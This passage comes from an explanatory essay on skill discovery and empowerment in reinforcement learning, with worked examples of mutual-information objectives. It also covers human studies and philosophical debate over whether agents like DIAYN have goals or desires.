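The alchemists, like CURIOUS, chose their goals from a list that someone else had written. Molinaro and colleagues note that people often make up their own goals, and some artificial agents do so in a limited way. RIG, which Lintunen and colleagues match with task performance, learns a compressed description of its camera images and generates imagined scenes from it to use as goals. A later extension favours goals that resemble rarely visited states, because these goals are less likely to be trivial. Lintunen and colleagues also mention OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system that writes tasks as computer code and aims for ones that are novel, interesting and suited to what the agent can already do.

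An agent that invents a goal also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. RIG uses the distance between the current scene and the imagined one, which works only for goals that an image can show. People can treat almost any outcome as a success, but this takes effort. In six experiments, Molinaro and Collins (2025, *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*) found that people learned less well when they had more possible goals to track, and better when a simple rule could summarise those goals. They propose that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which has limited capacity, and with practice turn it into a rule they can apply almost automatically.

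DIAYN's discriminator is also a learned test of success, but it learns from whatever the agent happens to do. A person who sets out to make a purple potion, by contrast, knows what would count as success before making one.

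## The view that skill discovery is empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent could bring about from its present situation, whether or not it does so. For example, someone who knows the recipes for five potions can do more than someone who knows none, even if they never brew one. Skill discovery can reasonably be called empowerment under another name, since both maximise the mutual information between what an agent chooses and what results. But an agent can become very good at using its skills without ever seeking out the situations where it could do the most.

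### The capacity of a channel

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure of how good a situation is for an agent that would work across species and tasks without being redesigned. Sugar is good for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and each gives its holder more options. Counting the available actions would be a crude measure, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

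They therefore treated acting as sending a message. The agent freely chooses a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the message arrives as the reading of its own sensors n steps later, S_{t+n}. Information theory calls such a link a channel. Its capacity is the most information it can carry when the sender uses the possible messages in the best proportions. Empowerment is this capacity:

E = max I(Aⁿ;S_{t+n})

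where the maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences.

If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. Suppose an agent senses its position on a grid and can move in four directions or stay put, which gives it 25 two-step action sequences. In the open, these lead to 13 different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. In a corner, they lead to only 6, so its empowerment is about 2.6 bits. An agent standing still in the open has the same empowerment as one moving around there.

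The definition counts only effects that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, this ability adds nothing to your empowerment. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has one result for an agent that senses only the page, but two for an agent that also feels its hands. Designers of skill-discovery methods likewise decide which effects count when they choose the discriminator's input, such as the ant's centre of mass.

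The effects don't have to be useful, either. An animal that lives in complete darkness gains no empowerment from having eyes, but if it can produce a flash that its eyes detect, having both increases its empowerment, whether or not the flash is useful.

### Finding the best proportions

The standard way to compute a capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. As *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) sets it out, the algorithm needs to know how likely each result is under each action sequence. It starts by giving all the sequences equal probability, and then repeats three steps:

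1. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log [p(s|a)/p(s)], where p(s) is the overall probability of result s under the current proportions. This measures how distinctive the sequence's results are.
2. Multiply the sequence's probability by e^d(a), with d(a) in nats, or by 2^d(a), with d(a) in bits.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The algorithm works equally well with skills in place of action sequences. Suppose skill 1 always leads to state A, skill 2 always leads to state B, and a third skill leads to A or B at random. If the three skills are used equally often, A and B are equally likely overall. The two reliable skills each have a d of 1 bit, and the random skill has a d of zero because its results match the average. The update therefore doubles the weight of each reliable skill and leaves the random skill's weight unchanged.

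| Updates so far | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Clumsy skill | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.941 |

The mutual information approaches the capacity, 1 bit, as the clumsy skill drops out of use.

Calculating empowerment by considering every action sequence is practical only for small problems. An agent with five actions has 25 two-step sequences but almost 10 million ten-step ones, and the calculation gives the empowerment of only one state.

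### The case for identity

The objective of variational intrinsic control is empowerment with skill codes in place of action sequences, and Gregor and colleagues presented their reward as an estimate of empowerment. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly described DIAYN as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are its skills.

The original definition gives this reading some support. Klyubin and colleagues wrote that an agent can increase its empowerment by going where it has more control, or by changing its sensors and actuators so that its actions have more distinguishable effects where it already is. Their 2005 experiments tested only the second way, using simulated evolution to change the sensors and actuators. If we treat the skill codes as an agent's actions, training the policy changes what each action does, much like evolving a better actuator.

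Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, say that they will use "empowerment" and mutual-information skill learning interchangeably. Five months later, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that "skill learning is not empowerment". Benjamin Eysenbach, the first author of the DIAYN paper, co-wrote both, so the disagreement is partly about which of several closely related quantities should be called empowerment.

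| | Empowerment as defined in 2005 | Variational intrinsic control | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | A fixed sequence of actions | A skill that reacts to the state | A skill that reacts to the state |
| How often it makes each choice | In the best proportions | In learned or fixed proportions | Equally often |
| What counts as the result | The sensor reading after n steps | The final state | Every state along the way |
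| What the calculation gives | The exact capacity | A lower bound on mutual information | A lower bound on mutual information |
| What the number is mainly for | Rating a situation | Training skills | Training skills |

Reactive skills no longer distinguish skill discovery from empowerment, because later definitions of empowerment allow them too. The other differences have more effect on what an agent learns.

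### What the agent keeps practising

With a fixed, uniform prior, the agent in the three-skill example stays at 0.667 bits until its skills change. If it optimises the prior, it can reach 1 bit by dropping the clumsy skill. The 1-bit figure is the better measure of what the agent can do now. But the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm treats the results of each action as fixed, whereas a skill's results can improve with practice.

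Suppose the agent could train the clumsy skill to reach a third state, C, which would raise the mutual information to 1.585 bits. An agent with a fixed prior practises the clumsy skill in a third of its trials, so it has a fair chance of learning to reach C. An agent that updates its prior as in the table would use the skill in only about one in 2,000 trials after ten updates. It would reach the capacity of its existing skills but probably never learn to reach C. Eysenbach and colleagues fixed the prior to avoid this Matthew effect.

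More practice does not always lead to a new ability, though. The clumsy skill earns an average reward of zero while it lands in A or B at random, because seeing either state leaves the observer's probability for that skill at 1/3. Reaching C would earn 1.585 bits. If the agent can't reach C, it still does better under the fixed prior by turning the clumsy skill into a copy of skill 1, which earns 0.585 bits and raises the average for the whole set to 0.918.

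Most methods also have a practical reason to fix the prior over codes. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that searching directly over probability distributions on policies is intractable, so these methods instead change the policy each code maps to.

According to Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, fixing the prior doesn't in principle lower the maximum mutual information if the codes are continuous. If the agent draws a code uniformly between 0 and 1, the policy can use skill 1 for every code below ½ and skill 2 for every code above it, which gives the full 1 bit. With only three whole-number codes, the policy can't divide them evenly between the two skills, and the most it can reach is 0.918 bits. With enough codes, a fixed prior and an optimised one therefore allow the same maximum, but they differ in what the agent practises before reaching it.

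Capacity can also be higher for a few reliable skills than for a larger number of less reliable ones. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which an agent can reliably reach two places with one from which it can reach three places less reliably. Suppose each of the three skills reaches its own target 80% of the time and each of the other two targets 10% of the time. The capacity is then 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit for two perfect skills. Each of the three skills would have to reach its target about 90% of the time to match the two perfect ones.

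Now suppose each place turns out to have a random reward, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent uses the skill with the highest expected reward. On average, it gets 0.56 with the two perfect skills and 0.59 with the three imperfect ones. The larger set is slightly more useful, although it has less empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with a finite number of states, more mutual information guarantees a higher minimum for this kind of expected reward, but the expected reward itself can be lower, as it is here.

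### Rating skills and rating states

Ji and colleagues distinguish potential from effective empowerment, following a distinction that Philippe Capdepuy drew in a 2011 thesis. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a given starting state. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from there:

E_pot(s₀) = max I(Z;S₊|s₀)

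where S₊ is a future state and the maximum is over both the policy and the skill prior. Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment is potential in this sense, since it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does.

Skill discovery raises effective empowerment. An agent that always starts in the same state and trains perfectly would learn skills whose effective empowerment equals that state's potential empowerment. To this extent, the identity view is right. However, such an agent has no reason to look for a better starting state.

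Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment goes up to the peak and stays there, because many trails lead down from it. A hiker who maximises effective empowerment takes a different trail down for each skill, so that an observer can identify the skill from where the hike ends. This hiker gets the full reward for a recognisable route at the bottom, even if there is nowhere further to go.

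Bastankhah and colleagues illustrate the same separation with a door that is open half the time, purely by chance. The same actions take the agent to the door whether it is open or locked, so both states give an observer the same evidence about which skill the agent used. The skill reward is therefore the same in both cases. But an agent at the open door has more control over what happens next, so its potential empowerment is higher.

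Variational intrinsic control comes closer than DIAYN to using both quantities, because its running average of rewards also estimates the empowerment of each starting state. But the agent doesn't use this average to decide where to go.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* adds the missing step with a second policy. The first policy learns skills, and their average reward from a given state estimates that state's potential empowerment. The estimate tends to be low because a partly trained set of skills can't do better than the best possible set. The second policy is rewarded with this estimate and learns to reach states where it is high. This second policy makes the agent prefer states with many possible outcomes.

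### Goal-reaching as a special case

The skill reward also depends on how good the discriminator is. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that an older method amounts to using a discriminator that never learns. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a target and a reward for getting close to it. Let the skill code z be the target state itself, and let the discriminator always guess that the target is near the agent's current state s, with a bell curve of width σ around it. Then

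log q(z|s) = −‖z − s‖²/(2σ²) + constant

so the reward rises as the agent approaches the target. If σ is 1 metre, the reward is 2 nats below its maximum at a distance of 2 metres, and 0.5 nats below it at 1 metre.

A fixed guess like this usually gives a very loose bound on mutual information, but it keeps the reward the same throughout training, which makes learning more stable. It also gives each code a meaning in advance, which DIAYN does not.

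Choi and colleagues also tried discriminators between these extremes. In one test, the agent moved a point while random gusts disturbed it in one direction. The discriminator could learn only the width of its bell curve in each direction, and it learned 0.37 for the calm direction and 1.65 for the windy one. They calculated that an error in the calm direction therefore counted about 4.5 times as much as one in the windy direction. In a ten-dimensional version, this agent reached its targets in a controllable direction faster than an agent whose discriminator had fixed widths.

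A neural network can give a much tighter bound, but its flexibility can be a problem early in training. The skills are nearly random then, and the network may separate them with convoluted boundaries that give the policy little useful guidance. Choi and colleagues limited how sharply the network's output could change from one state to the next. This raised the network's accuracy from 91% to 96% with 20 skills, but lowered it from 83% to 78% with 50.

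They had more success with a technique borrowed from goal-reaching, in which an agent that misses its target can still learn by treating the place it reached as the target. For skills, the discriminator predicts a code from the final state, and the policy trains as if it had been using that code. For a simulated humanoid with 1,000 codes, this raised the discriminator's accuracy from 10% to 76%.

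Choi and colleagues also tested how closely the same skills matched a target velocity. They took target states from expert policies that moved at various velocities and used the discriminator to choose a code for each state. With 10 or 20 codes, the humanoid improved on both tests. With 1,000 codes, its squared error on the velocity test rose from 0.33 to 1.57, although its skills became far easier to recognise. Making skills easier to distinguish therefore did not always improve control over something a person might ask for.

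The mathematical link is sound, but it makes "empowerment" a very broad term. If every method that maximises a lower bound on empowerment counts, then a robot that practises reaching a list of targets is also maximising empowerment, regardless of how loose the bound is or who wrote the list.

### Larger skill sets from better bounds

Andrew Levy and colleagues tried to get closer to the true capacity. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) introduces a new lower bound for short periods and extends it to longer ones with a hierarchy in which each level chooses goals for the level below. If every level sets ten goals in turn, for example, four levels cover 10,000 actions. A simulated ant with four levels learned skills that covered an area over 100 times larger than in earlier work. If the ant could reach each spot just as precisely, a hundredfold larger area would add log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of mutual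 information.

Many methods of this kind need a model that predicts how the environment will respond, which is difficult to learn from noisy, detailed observations. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) replaces the mutual information between skills and states with an objective that needs only a simpler model, which predicts a compressed summary of what the agent will observe. Agents trained this way learned about as many skills as the leading algorithm, which had access to a full model, and more than other methods that had to learn one. Levy and colleagues (2025) then examined how the representations such agents learn can leave out features that vary randomly from moment to moment.

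These results are a practical argument for the identity view, since treating skill discovery as capacity estimation has led to much larger skill sets. For the ant, though, the gain was that it could reach more places, which is only one kind of control.

### Control needs a model of the world

An agent can only count the options it knows about. A child who doesn't know that a box opens won't count playing with the toys inside as something they can do. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) raises this problem for agents that maximise empowerment, which often assume a fixed model of the world even though exploring would change that model.

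The study investigates how agents should balance curiosity, a drive for novelty or information, against competence, which it identifies with empowerment or control. It describes a feedback loop between the two. Curiosity dominates when the agent is very uncertain, and improves the agent's model. Competence then gives the agent new things to be curious about, as when a child who has learned to walk can explore further. Knowledge gained through curiosity in turn makes more advanced control possible, such as using tools.

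On this account, empowerment is only part of what drives exploration. The skill reward is similarly incomplete, so Strouse and colleagues added a disagreement bonus, which is in effect a curiosity reward.

### Empowerment in people

The largest human study of empowerment used *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine them to make up to 720 elements. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) define an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can lead to. A human, made from clay and life, can lead to 83 others, while an alien, made from space and life, leads only to a UFO.

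They analysed the choices of 29,493 players, who received no outside reward. The players could not know the full set of recipes, so the researchers used neural networks to estimate what a player might expect from the meanings of the words. The best model of players' choices combined empowerment with a preference for rarely used elements, and empowerment had the larger effect (0.38 against 0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after making an element with many uses, but not after merely making a successful combination.

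Brändle and colleagues then paid about 200 people to play one of two smaller versions. One kept the familiar elements, and the other had the same recipes but scrambled the pictures and gave the elements nonsense names. Empowerment influenced choices only in the version with familiar elements. The other players may still have wanted more options, but they had no way to guess which elements would provide them.

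The number of elements something can lead to is a measure of what it makes possible, as potential empowerment is. This count is not a channel capacity, although the two are related in a game without chance. The study is therefore evidence that people value options, but not that they enjoy having skills an observer could tell apart.

Studies of infants offer a closer parallel to the skill reward. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched what happened. In similar experiments, infants kept acting even when they only glanced at the result. They smiled and cooed when their own actions caused the effect, but not when it happened without them.

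Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, takes these findings as evidence that infants find something like empowerment rewarding. White's effectance would also explain the smiles, since it requires only that an action has an effect, but the varied kicks fit mutual information better. A baby who always made the same movement could have a large effect on the mobile, but the mutual information would be zero because an observer would have no different actions to tell apart.

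However, varying an action is also a good way to find out how something works. Gopnik argues that gaining control and learning about causes are closely connected, and Yiu and colleagues later developed this proposal. An agent can gain control by changing its beliefs to fit the world, as a scientist does, or by changing the world to fit its intentions, as an engineer does. The connection between a car's accelerator pedal and its speed, for example, did not exist until someone designed it.

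Skill discovery involves both kinds of change. Training the discriminator makes its guesses fit what the agent does, and training the policy changes what the agent does to make those guesses correct. If Gopnik is right, we shouldn't expect to tell from a baby's kicks whether it wants control or knowledge, because gaining one normally brings the other.

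## The view that skill discovery is a training method and not a motive

Few people would doubt that a kicking baby wants something, whether control or knowledge, but it is less obvious that a DIAYN agent wants anything. Researchers often describe skill discovery as pretraining, in which a network learns something generally useful before anyone gives it a task. Some image-recognition networks also pretrain on an objective based on mutual information, and nobody takes this as evidence of a motive. The reward for distinguishable skills may likewise be only a tool for preparing a policy. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what the reward is useful for and how an agent could train on it without wanting anything.

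### Skills as corners of a shape

The most precise answer to the question of usefulness comes from Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy only by where it spends its time. If P_t(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, the policy's state distribution is

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P_t(s)

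where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an agent in a corridor pulls one of three levers. Each lever sends it at random to room A, B or C, where it spends the rest of the trial. We can ignore the time in the corridor, which is the same for every lever. The last column of the table gives each lever's Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even mixture of levers 1 and 2.

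| Lever | Room A | Room B | Room C | Distance from the mixture (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

We can plot each lever as a point whose coordinates are the three probabilities. The agent can reach any point between the levers by choosing among them at random. If it tosses a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, its state distribution is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The achievable distributions therefore fill a triangle with a lever at each corner. In a larger world they fill a polytope, which is a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. Each corner corresponds to at least one policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

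If a task's reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is Σ ρ(s) r(s). This sum is always highest at a corner, although other points may tie with it. Each corner is also the best choice for some task. For example, lever 3 is best if only room C has a reward.

Mutual information is the average distance between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution across all the skills. To maximise it, an agent should use only the policies furthest from this average, which lie at corners. In the lever world, it should use levers 1 and 2 half the time each, which gives a mutual information of 0.31 nats. Using lever 3 would lower the mutual information because it is too close to the average of levers 1 and 2. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm uses the same distance to determine which actions get more weight.

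### The best start for an unknown task

Suppose the agent will later face a task about which it currently knows nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues ask which state distribution ρ it should start from. They define the cost of adapting to a task with reward r as

cost(ρ, r) = min [R_best − R(ρ*) + KL(ρ*‖ρ)]

Here ρ* is the distribution the agent adopts after adapting, R(ρ*) is its average reward, and R_best is the highest average reward any policy could achieve. The difference between the two rewards is called regret. The last term penalises changes in behaviour, and the agent chooses the ρ* that minimises the total.

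They prove that

min_ρ max_r cost(ρ, r) = max I(S;Z)

and that the best starting distribution is the average over the skills that maximise mutual information. An agent can start there by drawing one of those skills at random and running it.

Pushing skills apart can produce a good starting point, much as the most remote houses determine the best site for a fire station when the aim is to make the longest journey as short as possible. In the lever world, the even mixture of levers 1 and 2 is at most 0.31 nats from any other achievable distribution. If the agent started by always pulling lever 1, it would be 1.46 nats from lever 2.

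For the even mixture, one of the worst possible tasks gives a reward of 0.58 in room A, −1.50 in room B and zero in room C. The agent does best to switch entirely to lever 1. Its regret is then zero, and its total penalty of 0.31 nats comes from changing its behaviour.

This result gives the objective a purpose that doesn't require the agent to have a motive. A designer who wants a robot to be ready for any task has reason to maximise mutual information even if the robot doesn't care about it, just as a town has reason to put its fire station in the right place.

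### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns an agent that adapts. A simpler way to use the skills is to try them all and keep the best, but this can work badly. In the lever world, if only room C has a reward, each of the two learned skills reaches it a tenth of the time, while lever 3 leads there a fifth of the time.

The problem grows with the size of the world, because a set of skills that maximises mutual information usually contains no more distinct skills than there are states. Eysenbach and colleagues show this by counting unknowns and equations. With |S| states, the average distribution has |S| − 1 free values, since the probabilities must add up to 1. The distance from the average to the skills is one more unknown, which makes |S| in total. Every skill in use must lie at that same distance, so each one adds an equation. |S| equations determine all the unknowns, and the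 equation for another skill would hold only by coincidence. The proof assumes no such coincidences, though a highly symmetrical world might have some.

A world with |S| states and |A| actions can have up to |A|^|S| corners. With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, but the agent can learn at most 10 distinct skills, one per state, and extra skill codes would only produce duplicates. A robot with continuous joint angles has so many states that this limit hardly matters in practice, but its set of skills may still lack most of the policies that would be best for some task.

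Eysenbach and colleagues tried two other ways to find the missing corners. They first included actions in the mutual information, which allows up to |S| × |A| skills, but in their example the skills still covered only three of the six corners. They also considered training a separate policy to repeat each possible action in each state. This fails on a task that rewards two states equally, because the best policy stays in whichever of the two it is already in, while each trained policy heads for one particular state.

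The agent leaves out lever 3 because it is close to the average of the other two, so according to the theorem, switching to it should require a change of only 0.04 nats. But this assumes an idealised agent that can adapt in a single exact step, directly changing how much time it spends in each state. A real agent can change only the weights of its network, and then has to see where the new policy takes it. If it has practised only levers 1 and 2, it still has to discover what lever 3 does. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for a "somewhat unrealistic" model of later learning.

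The theorem also doesn't directly explain why DIAYN's skills sped up learning on the benchmark tasks, because that training started from the best skill for each task, not from the average of all the skills. It assumes that the agent uses its skills in the best proportions and that each skill can have its own network, but DIAYN draws its skills equally often and fits them all into one network.

The guarantee also concerns only the worst case. Someone who wants a robot to walk or carry things may reasonably prefer a starting point that is better for those tasks and worse for unusual ones.

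### A reward the policy never sees

Skill discovery could be useful for later tasks and still be a motive. Children want to play, even though play probably prepares them for adult life. The way a DIAYN agent trains gives stronger reasons to doubt that it has a motive.

The training loop draws the skill code, so the agent does not choose what it practises. The discriminator is a separate network, and the policy never receives its prediction. The reward goes to the learning algorithm, which uses it to adjust the policy's weights. When training ends, the designer usually fixes the weights and can delete the discriminator. A half-cheetah that learned to run under code 7 still runs whenever it receives code 7, although nothing now checks whether an observer could recognise the skill.

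The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever computations in a network led to it, and that the trained network doesn't have to represent reward or aim at it. Similarly, people like sugar because natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but they don't usually eat it in order to have more descendants. If a trained skill in Gregor and colleagues' first grid world aims at anything, it more plausibly aims at its own small area than at being easy to identify.

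The online question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts Turner's position with an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that many kinds of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. The objection is most convincing for agents that plan, because they predict how much reward each course of action will bring and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument was about algorithms that train a policy without a model for planning.

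DIAYN's policy does not plan. DADS agents plan only after skill discovery, and they do so to maximise the reward for a task that someone has given them, not to become more predictable or easier to recognise. Turner's argument therefore seems to apply to both methods, at least if having a motive means that the skill-discovery reward is a factor in the agent's own decisions.

### Goals that come from a history of learning

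In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) defends a different account, in which an agent's goals depend on how it came to act as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action only if the agent has learned to produce it in response to certain conditions. For example, a bird may learn to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Butlin thinks this theory is too generous, because it would also make an agent of AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs. AlexNet's labels don't affect which photograph it sees next, so it can't learn to give one label in order to set up a later success.

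Reinforcement learners can do this. One common algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the future reward Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action there. If the new state is promising, the estimate rises even when R is zero. Credit for a reward therefore spreads back to the earlier actions that made it possible. On Butlin's account, a system is an agent if it learned its behaviour through a process that is sensitive to this kind of instrumental value.

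DIAYN passes this test. Its skills, for example, all went down a narrow hallway to reach a room where they could spread out. Suppose there are 50 skills, the hallway takes five steps, and γ is 0.9. The reward is zero in the hallway and 3.9 nats per step in the room. Ignoring the bonus for random actions, the discounted future reward at the start of the hallway is 0.9⁵ × 3.9/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 23 nats, and staying there would earn nothing. The agent learns to walk down the hallway because of the reward it can earn in the room. The discriminator learns as AlexNet does, by comparing each guess with the correct answer, so it would not be an agent on its own.

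Butlin also counts systems that have stopped learning as agents, because their actions still result from the right kind of history. This weakens the argument that the motive must disappear when the reward does. By the same reasoning, a trained DIAYN skill still has the goal of being distinguishable, because its actions persisted through training by helping to make it distinguishable.

Butlin and Turner may agree about what the trained network does. For Butlin, a goal sets a standard for judging an agent's actions. Suppose a designer changes skill 8 so that it goes to the same corner as skill 7. Skill 7 now fails by the standard under which it trained, but it will keep going to the corner. It has a goal in Butlin's sense, yet it does nothing to pursue that goal when circumstances change. Butlin says explicitly that this account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

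In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which search ahead with a model of the environment can act for reasons, which is a more demanding kind of agency. A DADS agent searching for a route to a target might qualify, but its reason for acting would be to reach the target.

### Desire as what drives learning

Some philosophers tie desire much more closely to reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Timothy Schroeder, building on Dretske's work, proposed instead that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later developed this into a reward theory of desire. According to Notre Dame Philosophical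 Reviews' discussion of *In Praise of Desire*, they do not consider motivation or pleasure essential to desire.

The theory is appealing partly because of cases in which someone seems to act without a matching desire. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) recalls Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems wrong to conclude that he wants them on. A trained skill that always returns to its corner might likewise be a disposition to go there without a desire to be there.

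The reward theory also has some support from neuroscience. Neurons in two areas of the midbrain release dopamine when an animal receives a reward, or when the reward differs from what the animal expected. The dopamine changes connections elsewhere in the brain and influences movement and pleasure. Schroeder argues that we should identify desire with this learning system because it is the common cause of the things we associate with desire.

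If this is right, it doesn't matter much that DIAYN's discriminator is outside the policy. The brain's reward system is also separate from the areas that control movement, and the theory attributes desires to the whole creature. During training, a DIAYN agent has a system that registers how recognisable its current skill is and uses the result to change its behaviour.

The agent must also be able to represent what it treats as a reward. Tan argues in *Can machines have desires?* that ordinary reinforcement learners can. Tan's example is a program that moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. One part, the actor, chooses the movements. Another, the critic, predicts the reward and corrects its prediction when the actual reward differs. Tan relies on Nicholas Shea's theory that a system's internal states represent something if the system uses them to produce a result reliably in varied circumstances,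 and if a process such as learning explains why it does so.

The argument seems to carry over to DIAYN, which also trains with an actor and a critic. If anything, it is easier to make there, because a programmer wrote the rule that rewards the pole balancer, whereas the DIAYN agent's own discriminator learns to estimate how recognisable each state makes the skill.

Pober accepts much of this picture but thinks desire depends on the reward a creature expects, not the reward it receives. In Pober's example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. On the original theory, she apparently desired them before she tasted them, because her brain was already set up to treat them as rewarding. Pober thinks she begins to desire them only when her brain begins to predict that they will be rewarding. The corresponding part of a DIAYN agent is the critic,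 which predicts future reward, rather than the discriminator. On Pober's view, then, the agent has no desire to reach a new state that would make a skill perfectly recognisable until it has learned to expect a reward there.

The theories therefore disagree about what a DIAYN agent wants, and about whether it still wants it after training:

| Theory | During training | After the designer freezes the policy and deletes the other networks |
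|---|---|---|
| Desire as a disposition to act | To reach the skill's usual states, if the agent has beliefs about how to reach them | The same |
| Desire as what the system treats as a reward | To be recognisable | Nothing |
| Desire as what the system expects to be rewarding | To reach whatever the critic predicts will be rewarding | Nothing |
| Goals as a product of past learning | To be recognisable | The same |

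People keep their desires while asleep, and philosophers call these standing desires. Schroeder explains them by how the reward system is organised, since it would still produce a learning signal if the right representation occurred. A DIAYN agent could have a standing desire in this sense if its training has stopped but its discriminator and learning algorithm have been kept rather than deleted.

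Critics have attacked the step from reward to desire. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that "reward" ordinarily means something a person deserves or has consciously worked for, which is not its meaning in reinforcement learning. If engineers had called the number an "update signal", connecting it with desire might have seemed less natural. Schroeder can answer that his case rests on what the reward system does in the brain, whatever we call it. But that system drives learning, gives rise to pleasure and influences attention, whereas DIAYN's learning signal only adjusts the networks' weights. Most of the evidence that makes the theory attractive as an account of human desire is therefore missing for the machine.

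The theory also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, if it could represent sunny days and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hard to swallow. Someone who finds it absurd will not be persuaded that a DIAYN agent has desires, because the agent can move but gives no sign of feeling anything.

Other philosophers separate genuine desires from compulsions such as the radio man's, and count only the genuine ones towards a person's welfare. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* proposes two ways to make this distinction. Under both, AI systems that can have desires can have genuine ones, so it doesn't by itself exclude machines.

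Even if we accept the reward theory, it implies that a DIAYN agent wants to be recognisable, and that going to a particular corner is only a way of satisfying that desire. The desire need not lead to mastery, since someone who wanted to be recognised might become good at something or might just wear unusual clothes.

### Choosing skills and never finishing

The training loop doesn't always determine which skills the agent practises. In variational intrinsic control, the agent can learn its own skill prior, which looks like a preference among skills. If the agent learns to kick mostly when a ball is nearby, it seems to be choosing for a reason.

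However, a stronger preference usually means expecting to get more from one option than from another. In the example with three skills and two outcomes, the best prior draws skill 1 twice as often as skill 2, yet both have a reward of exactly 1 bit. Once the prior has settled, the agent prefers the skills it uses to those it has dropped, but the proportions among the skills in use only balance the outcomes.

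On Butlin's account, the learned prior also counts less towards agency than the policy does. The agent adjusts the prior using only each trial's reward, regardless of whether the skill leaves the agent in a better position for the next trial. In this respect, the agent is similar to a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin does not generally count such programs as agents, because they do not learn to use one choice to improve the situation for the next.

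The argument that the reward stops when training ends is easier to challenge, because nothing in the mutual-information objective requires training to end. In variational intrinsic control, each trial begins where the last one finished, so training could continue for as long as the agent exists. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise their field for treating learning as the search for a task's solution rather than as adaptation. If they are right, researchers separate the training phase from the finished policy out of habit, and we shouldn't infer from this what an agent could want.

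If skill 8 began to copy skill 7 in an agent that kept learning, the discriminator's predictions would become less certain, both skills would receive less reward, and the policy would gradually separate them again. This is closer to what we expect from a motive, because the agent's behaviour would keep changing until the skills were distinct again. But the correction would come through further training, without the agent noticing the problem and deciding to fix it.

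### Tests for a motive

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal is acting out of habit or to get a result. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing in a separate session, and then give the rat the lever again without any food. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing.

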